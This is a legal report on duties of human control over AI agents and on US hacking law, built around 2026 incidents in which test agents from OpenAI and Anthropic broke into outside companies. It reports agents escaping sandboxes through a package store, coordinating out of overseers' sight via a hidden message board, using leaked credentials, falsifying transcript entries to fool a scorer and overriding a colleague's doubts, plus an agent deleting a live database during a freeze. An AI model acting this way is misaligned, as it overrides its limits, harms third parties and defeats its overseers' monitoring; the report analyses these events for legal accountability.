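# Legal requirements for human control over autonomous AI agents, and how they relate to computer-misuse law

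## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what does it mean in law to control one?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Two bodies of law are relevant to agents. The first, partly in force and partly still in bills, requires companies to ensure that people can set an agent's limits, monitor it, correct it and stop it. The second is computer-misuse law, or hacking law, which punishes people who enter computers without permission. Legislatures wrote it with human intruders in mind. Both are relevant to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), calls this perhaps the clearest reported case so far of a fully autonomous intrusion by AI.

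### An agent that books a trip

An ordinary chatbot asked for a cheap flight to Lisbon suggests options, and the traveller makes the booking. An agent given the same request, along with a range of dates, a price ceiling and a card number, opens a browser, compares fares, logs in to the traveller's airline account, fills in the passenger form and pays. If the fare has risen by checkout, it goes back and tries another airline without being told to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) uses nearly the same example in its analysis of a bill, *SB 1106*, to explain why agents raise legal questions beyond the accuracy of their output, which is the concern with chatbots. These questions include whether an agent chooses appropriate actions, uses its tools safely and respects legal and personal boundaries.

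The booking agent uses a language model to plan. The developer gives the model instructions, some memory and a set of tools. The tools matter most for the law, because without them the model can only write text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of recommendations for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), singles out the "computer use agent", whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by scrolling, clicking and typing.

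IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. It instead describes common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. The wording matters once legal duties depend on it, and the California bill shows how it can go wrong. The bill's June 2026 text covered only "stochastic" AI (systems whose output involves chance) that could break up a task, act through tools or accounts, and reach beyond its own network. Because a system had to do all three, the definition would not have covered a booking agent confined to one travel company's network. The committee found this definition neither simple nor broad. The replacement covers systems that can pursue goals by breaking them into tasks, adjust to results without waiting for the user, and act in the world, for instance by running code or making purchases. The Center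 for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that the committee quotes, says the bill would be the first US law, state or federal, to define agentic AI. On 26 August 2026, the bill tracker GovBuddy's page *SB 1106* (2026) listed the bill as still before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

A definition of an agent can also create a loophole if it depends on how little oversight the system has. Senator Warner's office, in its summary of the *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a pending federal bill on consumers' agents, describes an agent as a system that makes decisions "with minimal human oversight". If a law on human control used that phrase, a company could add a weak approval step, then argue that its system had more than minimal oversight and so was no longer an agent subject to the law. That argument would be harder to make if the law defined agents by their capabilities.

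"Autonomous" needs some care too. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. A booking agent that can only read fares has a small action-space however freely it plans. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw much the same line and go on to argue that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user:

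- operator: the user plans and the agent helps on request;
- collaborator: the two share the planning and the work;
- consultant: the agent plans and asks for the user's views;
- approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential;
- observer: the user can read the logs and press an off-switch, and that is all.

If they are right, lawmakers can regulate an agent's level of autonomy as well as its capability, by requiring developers to choose a lower level. But the chosen level limits an agent only if the agent adheres to it. Press reports cited by the California Assembly Committee describe a 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Its user, who was an approver by design, had told it not to proceed without human approval.

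Whether "fully autonomous" agents exist therefore also depends on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that no such agents are yet in operation. But Alston & Bird uses the same term for the July intrusion, meaning that no person directed the steps.

### Developer, operator, user

The developer builds the model, the operator runs the agent, and the user is the person for whom it acts. Many legal documents call the operator the "deployer", and Feng and colleagues use "operator" differently, to mean a hands-on user. In the travel example, the three could be an AI laboratory, a booking company and a traveller. One party can hold all three roles, as when a laboratory runs its own model for its own purposes. IMDA adds separate roles for the firms that supply platforms and tools, and warns that involving so many parties can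 diffuse accountability.

The airline has none of these roles. It owns the computer the agent logs in to, and hacking law exists largely to protect parties like it.

The agent itself is not part of the chain of legal responsibility. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal codes, defines a "person" as a human being and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, so software does not qualify. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes in *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) that accountability generally runs to the people and entities behind the agent. That leaves open which of them is accountable. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected. Responsibility could fall on the user, who gave a vague order,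 the operator, who let the agent act on it, or the developer, whose model interpreted it broadly.

### The forms that control can take

Human control is people's practical ability to set an agent's limits, see what it does, correct it and stop it. It takes several forms, which serve different purposes.

*Limits on scope and permissions* are set before the agent starts. The traveller gives it a card with a cap of 600 euros and no access to her email. Security engineers call this "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. It also prefers limits built into the system to instructions in the prompt, which a model may not follow. The Replit user had only an instruction. In one of IMDA's case studies, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong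 company, issues a payroll agent a credential each month with a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything the credential doesn't allow.

*Approval before an action* means the agent fills the basket, then waits for a person to approve the order. IMDA recommends it for steps that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without asking, but by default it asks before editing a file, running a command or contacting the network.

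*Live monitoring* lets a person or another program notice trouble as it happens, such as the agent failing a login several times in a row. *Logs* record what the agent did for later review. They do not prevent harm at the time, but they may be the only evidence of how an intrusion happened and who had reason to expect it.

*Shutdown* is the means to suspend or stop the agent. It does not undo what the agent has already done, such as paying for a ticket. It also depends on monitoring, because someone has to notice a problem before they can stop the agent in response.

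### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents usually describe human control in terms of a "loop", which DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) explains as a general term for a decision-making process. With a *human in the loop*, the agent stops for a person to approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name both, along with "human-in-command", meaning control over whether and how to use the system.

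Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide that repeats the EU expert group's account, describes a human in the loop as the *capability* to intervene in every decision. According to *Four arrangements, one name*, by the software vendor Prove AI, a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance defines the term as requiring human approval. The booking agent would have to wait for approval at the checkout under the Cambridge definition, but under the guide's it could pay unless somebody stepped in. A statute or contract that says only "human in the loop" leaves unclear which of these it requires.

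If the traveller had to approve every click, they would still do most of the work of booking, and IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. People who face too many approval requests stop reading them. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, because very few refusals and very quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. A person on the loop may instead have too little time to intervene, since an agent could finish its work before they understand the first alert.

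The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes such failures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, both experienced and novice readers were significantly less accurate. Overseers can also lack authority. When Ofqual, the English exams regulator, graded pupils by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Neither case involved an agent. Oversight is probably harder for agents, because someone watching software click through web pages has far less time to think than a radiologist.

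The EDPS defines *human oversight* as a person's active involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses the term for supervision of a system while it is in use. Human control is broader because it also includes the limits someone sets before the agent runs.

### What makes a hacking offence

Most hacking offences require that a person gains access to a computer, lacks authorisation, and has the state of mind specified in the statute (the mental element, or *mens rea*). A dismissed clerk who logs in to the payroll system with her old password meets all three requirements if she knows that her permission has ended. A current clerk who opens the wrong folder by mistake may have gained access without authorisation, but she lacks the required state of mind.

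Suppose the booking agent finds that the airline keeps cheaper fares on a staff portal, and guesses a password to get in. It has accessed the portal without the airline's permission, while the traveller who asked for a cheap flight was asleep. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute in the United States, requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, in some circumstances, intentionally, according to Alston & Bird. In July 2026 the firm knew of no case on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by an AI agent.

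Much therefore depends on which mental element a law requires. The Model Penal Code ranks these elements from most to least blameworthy and treats strict liability, which requires no mental element, as an exception. Its definitions are the clearest starting point, although federal hacking law does not follow its scheme throughout.

| Mental element | What the law asks | Example with the booking agent |
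|---|---|---|
| Intention ("purposely") | Was this the person's conscious object? | The operator tells the agent to break into the staff portal. |
| Knowledge | Was the person aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result? | The operator wants only cheap fares, but knows the agent will break in to find them. |
| Recklessness | Did the person consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk? | The operator sees the agent guess passwords in a test and releases it unchanged. |
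| Negligence | Should the person have been aware of such a risk? | The operator never tests the agent and misses what any careful company would have found. |
| Strict liability | Did it happen? | The operator answers for the break-in however careful it was. |

The mental states that matter most for agents are recklessness and negligence, which differ in whether the operator is aware of the risk. An operator that carries on after seeing a warning moves from negligence to recklessness, even if its agent's behaviour does not change. Both require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so an ordinary slip is not enough. Where an offence names no mental element, the Code requires at least recklessness. It allows strict liability only for minor violations and under statutes outside the Code whose makers plainly intended it.

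Deliberate ignorance may not reduce a person's culpability. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. American courts have a related doctrine of "wilful blindness", which Alston & Bird expects to matter for companies that deploy powerful agents and deliberately avoid asking how they get their results.

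### Before the harm and after it

These questions can arise in criminal or civil cases. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for compensation or an order to stop, and needs only to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. The CFAA provides for both, so the operator could face a prosecution and a claim from the airline over a single break-in. Some civil claims depend only on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a lack of care is easier to prove than knowledge. Regulators often enforce duties of human control, and they can order changes or seek a penalty before anyone is harmed.

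A control duty applies before any harm, so a company can break it even when nothing goes wrong. A hacking offence applies after an intrusion or an attempt, and depends on who did it and with what state of mind. Suppose a booking company's agent has no spending limit, log or off-switch, but books ten thousand trips without a fault. Under a law that requires those controls, the company is in breach from the first day, but no hacking statute applies. If a competitor installs every control the law demands and its agent still gets into an airline's staff portal, the airline has suffered an intrusion even though the competitor has met its control duties. A prosecutor may then find that no developer, operator or user knew about it.

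## What did AI agents do in 2026 that put the law to the test?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Both companies were testing their own models, so no customer's request could explain what happened. A court would mostly examine the companies' own conduct, including what their staff had already seen and how soon they noticed the intrusions.

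### The test and its safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that, before releasing a model, it runs such tests to learn what the model can do and which safeguards it needs.

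For that reason OpenAI deliberately ran the agents without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products: filters that block high-risk cyber activity, standing instructions, and automatic review of risky actions. In its own preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to under one percent of the original rate. This suggests that the public products are safer than the tested agents, but also that OpenAI had effective precautions available and chose to test without them.

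The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments with no direct connection to the internet. But they could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install tools. Artifactory had internet access for fetching packages, and it became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that each agent was clearly told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Some tasks could not be solved that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came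 from those 198.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen

OpenAI's investigation traced attempts to get past the sandbox back to early May. For any offence or claim that depends on awareness of a risk, the more important question is what people at the company knew at the time. OpenAI describes several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
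- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked.
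- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They went on to break out through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI had known about.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

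OpenAI's conduct could be read as carelessness or as conscious risk-taking. It repaired the flaw it had found and could not have repaired one it did not know about. But it knew that agents had just taken control of the service connecting their sandboxes to the outside, and it restarted the tests two days later. Which reading a court adopts would depend partly on whether it treats what a research team and on-call staff knew as the company's knowledge.

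Agents had also misused Hugging Face earlier. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project found six users' access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and run a program that relayed the agents' web requests. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

### The intrusion

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board in Artifactory and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

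On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software, to go steadily deeper. OpenAI reports that they:

- ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets on Hugging Face's live service, and gained full control of at least one underlying machine;
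- downloaded four private code repositories;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal network and staff messaging;
- copied private test data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and put some of what they took in public datasets.

They also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's source code, but the change never reached the live service.

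Hugging Face describes the damage to its customers more narrowly. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company's technical timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline lists five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, as the only customer content that the agents accessed. The agents also read operational records tied to search queries. The two accounts are compatible because stolen company credentials and source code are not customer content. The difference matters for a legal claim because the company suffered a much wider intrusion than its customers did.

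The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. It starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face because it includes their use of another computer as a staging post. That computer belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and was running a similar test. The customer's application required no login, but the agents exploited it to take full control of the environment it ran in. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents also used a previously leaked password to store files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

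### What the agents were after

Hugging Face inferred that the agents attacked it to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' records that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out their flags by a forbidden method. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. The scorer did not check transcripts, and the attack gained the agents nothing. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

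The models also wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some of it addressed whether they had permission. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token and called this "arguably unauthorized". According to OpenAI, another wrote that its task did not extend to Hugging Face and paused until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These passages cannot count as a defendant's state of mind, but they show that the warning existed in writing during the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

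### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. A large share of the agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. There is no report that anyone at OpenAI stopped them because of the attack.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so they used a model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI had switched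 off filters of this general kind for the agents that carried out the attack.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its internal systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's store and took control of a host machine. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realized they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July, and four days later shut down a leftover version from the same family.

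Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The main sequence of events is well supported, because Hugging Face reconstructed much of it before it knew whose agents were involved. The evidence about what OpenAI knew is weaker, because it comes mostly from OpenAI, which had outside lawyers helping with its response and may face legal claims over the same events.

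The outside inquiry does not fill that gap. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although they state that, apart from the redactions they mark, none hid anything important to their conclusions. The inquiry did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found no sign that the model lied to them but cannot rule it out.

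Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI states that no such attempt that it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the researchers, unless it keeps a separate record. Before relying on any logs, a court would need to establish which ones the agents could not reach.

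### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). The review found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had carried out three intrusions, the earliest in April. Each model had been doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden flag.

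A "configuration error" had left these agents with access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), so they did not have to break out. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. These facts make it harder to argue that anyone at Anthropic consciously ignored a risk than to argue the same about OpenAI, where staff had seen agents getting out. It would be more natural to claim that Anthropic should have checked the connection.

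Anthropic's wording implies that responsibility may also be shared. It notified an "evaluation partner" along with the three organisations, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It suspended all cyber tests that day, had identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified those affected on 27 July. But about three months had passed since the first intrusion, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. They might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

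The table lists the facts most likely to matter in a legal case, and lists the May misuse of Hugging Face accounts as a separate incident.

| Incident | Task and safeguards | Internet access intended? | Link outside known? | Harm | Who noticed | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use Hugging Face accounts, 26 May | Research work; agents wanted a particular file | Through a controlled web service | Yes, OpenAI had built the service | Agents used exposed user tokens to create a repository and run a relay | OpenAI, apparently in its later investigation | Three months to the technical report |
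| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Cyber test; told to use only the specified weakness; product safeguards off | No direct access | Yes, agents had misused Artifactory since May; the flaw used in July was new | Private code, credentials and test data taken; a Modal customer's system also taken over | Hugging Face | Three days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI, from the end of the intrusion |
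| Anthropic models enter three organisations, from April | Capture-the-flag exercises | No | No, a configuration error left it open | Unauthorised access to live systems | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure; two victims had noticed nothing | About three months from the first intrusion; six days from discovery |

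## Is it a crime under US hacking law when an AI agent breaks in on its own?

On the facts that have come out, the 2026 intrusions by AI agents were probably not a crime under US hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers almost everything the agents did at Hugging Face. But the offences that might apply also require a person who meant to enter or damage the computer, or who knew they were entering it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have had Hugging Face in mind. Lawyers who think a prosecution is possible have tried to establish the required intent or knowledge in several ways, including by arguing recklessness and by pointing to the company's experience of earlier break-outs.

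### The offences

The Act is section 1030 of Title 18 (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) of the U.S. Code. It protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly any computer on the internet. Five of its offences could apply to a break-in by an agent.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
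| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intentional access | 1 year; 5 years if done for commercial advantage, to further another crime or civil wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(4) | The same kind of access, furthering a fraud and obtaining something of value | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years with a listed harm, more for serious injury or death; otherwise 1 year |
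| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access, reckless damage | 5 years with a listed harm; otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access; nothing further as to the damage | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more protected computers, and a threat to public health or safety. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Merely copying a file may not count as damage, but it counts as obtaining information under (a)(2). "Loss" includes the victim's reasonable costs of investigating the break-in and restoring its systems.

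Suppose a student breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity, and her commands crash a server. If she meant to crash it, she has committed the offence in (a)(5)(A). If she saw that the server was struggling and carried on, (a)(5)(B) applies. If she had no reason to expect a crash, (a)(5)(C) still applies, provided the hospital suffered a loss. She meant to break in in all three cases, and only her attitude to the damage differs.

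### When a computer is off limits

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police officer had not broken the Act by using a work database for a purpose his job didn't allow. His job gave him access to the database, but he had run a licence-plate search in exchange for money, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. A person who may obtain information for some purposes doesn't violate the Act by obtaining it for a forbidden one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

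The Court called the test "gates-up-or-down", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. A person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same applies to each area within it. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long Running Circuit Split Over CFAA* (2021) explains that someone with permission to use a computer exceeds that permission by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

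Most of what happened at Hugging Face is easy to classify under this test. The agents found user credentials in a public dataset that anyone was free to read. But the public was not free to log in with other people's credentials or to run code through flaws in Hugging Face's software. On the way, the agents also took over a Modal customer's application, which is a little harder to classify because the application required no login. Reaching it was probably lawful, but its owner had not invited the public to take control of the environment it ran in.

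Federal prosecutors also follow the Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, last updated in May 2022. They may charge access without authorisation only if nobody with the power to permit the access had done so, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised, and a prosecution would serve the department's enforcement goals. They must be ready to prove that the defendant knew those facts at the time, with evidence such as a technical barrier (even one that failed), a clear written warning, or the defendant's own statements. Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, but it makes a federal charge less likely where their knowledge is in doubt.

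The policy also directs prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. This exception covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that class of computer or service safer. It fits the intrusion poorly, because OpenAI's staff were running a security test to study their own models and had no plan to test Hugging Face's defences. OpenAI could still cite the purpose of its test as a reason for leniency.

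### The evidence, element by element

A prosecutor would have little trouble proving the physical acts. The agents entered another company's computers without permission and obtained private code, credentials and test data. They also altered a private code repository and gained full control of at least one machine, which probably impaired the integrity of Hugging Face's systems.

The losses look large enough for the more serious offences. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026), the software developer Laurie Voss notes that Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, and puts the cost well above the statutory threshold. The agents also ran code on 41 data-processing workers, which could satisfy the ten-computer test if a court treated each worker as a separate computer and found damage to at least ten.

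Two of the five offences can be set aside. Subsection (a)(4) requires intent to defraud, and the agents' main deception was aimed at the automated scorer in OpenAI's own test, which would make OpenAI the party deceived. Subsection (a)(5)(A) requires a person to knowingly send the harmful code and intend the damage, and there is no sign that anyone did. The other three all require intentional access, so a prosecutor has to find a defendant who intended it.

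An AI model probably cannot commit the offence itself. Some of the agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and probably had no permission. Voss reports that a commentator at the legal site Above the Law relied on such purposeful behaviour to treat the models as having the necessary intent. However, the Act applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and its definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies, governments and any "legal or other entity". A court would probably read the last phrase as covering other organisations, since everything else listed after "individual" is an organisation. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has taken the view that an agent cannot itself violate the Act, though the party using it might. Punishing a model would also achieve little. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, whose paper Voss summarises, concluded that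 it would require enormous changes to the law, while smaller adjustments and more civil liability would bring most of the benefit.

The employees who are possible defendants are those who launched the test, the on-call staff who advised in June that the run need not stop, and those who restarted testing on 7 July. They knew different things about the agents' earlier conduct. But by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew that its agents had entered Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. An employee who didn't know about the access could not have been aware of the facts that made it unauthorised. An agent's note that its conduct was "arguably unauthorized" would be strong evidence against a human who had written it, but it could incriminate an employee only if that employee had read it in time. Someone who watched an agent inside Hugging Face and deliberately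 let it continue would be in much greater danger of prosecution, but no published account describes such a person.

A corporation is a "person" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and can commit its offences. Federal courts usually convict a company for a crime that an employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If no employee intended the access, courts cannot convict the company on this basis. Nobody can imprison a company, but a conviction would be expensive for an AI developer because the court must order the forfeiture of personal property used to commit the offence, which might include the servers and perhaps even the model.

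Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued at a Senate hearing for holding OpenAI responsible. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on the OpenAI incidents. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Imagining a human employee in the agent's place shows how much of the offence is already on record. But it also adds intent, the element in dispute, because a court could attribute an employee's intentions to OpenAI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had done the same thing, but says the law treats an AI agent very differently, "at least for now" (quoted in The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally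 responsible?*).

Weil compares an employer to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. In Voss's account of the comparison, the agents were more like the first bouncer because they pursued the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. OpenAI would therefore have a weak defence if the law treated agents as employees. The law doesn't treat them that way, and a court is unlikely to start doing so in a criminal case, where judges resolve serious doubts about a statute in the defendant's favour.

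Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a less drastic change in *The Phantom Agent*, another paper that Voss discusses. They argue that courts have always inferred and imputed intent to decide who should answer for an act, not just to describe what was in someone's head. In their view, courts could therefore attribute an agent's acts to the people behind it without treating the agent as a person. Voss finds this persuasive but knows of no law that does it.

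### Reckless about what?

The most developed argument for liability under the existing Act appears in *AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The paper points out that (a)(5)(B) already contains a recklessness standard, and suggests that a company could meet it if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and left it some connection to outside networks.

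Considerable evidence indicates that OpenAI knew of a risk. Its staff had seen agents misuse the package store that linked the sandboxes to the internet, and tests resumed two days after responders found that store compromised. In May, researchers from OpenAI and several other institutions also published a paper on ExploitGym, the test used in July. Voss reports that in their trials an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a weakness other than the assigned one. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt to exploit a target, and in 88.2 percent of runs they stopped the agent before it used any tools.

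So OpenAI had evidence that agents strayed from their instructions and that its filters could prevent attacks. The paper is weaker evidence that agents would attack outsiders, because an agent that finds a second flaw in a practice target hasn't left the test. The episodes with the package store are more damaging to OpenAI on that point. In its defence, OpenAI could argue that testing a model's full abilities requires turning the filters off. Voss cites the common analogy that removing a car's brakes for a crash test doesn't make the crash a crime. The analogy works only if the car stays on the test track, and OpenAI had reason to doubt that its barriers would hold.

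Even if a jury found OpenAI reckless, a conviction under (a)(5)(B) would also require proof that it intended the access. A defendant must "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly" cause damage, so recklessness applies only to the damage. Voss makes this objection, and the structure of the Act supports it. Under (a)(5)(C), a person who intentionally breaks in is guilty even if the damage was a complete accident. Proving recklessness would therefore only allow a longer sentence, and it could not replace proof that OpenAI intended the access.

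A defendant has to intend the access that lacks authorisation. Otherwise, a company would commit a crime whenever a lawful connection led somewhere unexpected. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI intended its agents to access the practice targets and the package store, and was reckless about where they would go next. But OpenAI had permission to use those systems, which were its own, so intending that access is not enough.

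Cohen and colleagues support their theory with two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a civil claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. Both cases show that a person can "access" a computer through software and need not foresee the harm. However, Morris released a program he had written to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to customers' cars, so each meant to reach the kind of computer that the software reached. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant the agents to reach any outside company.

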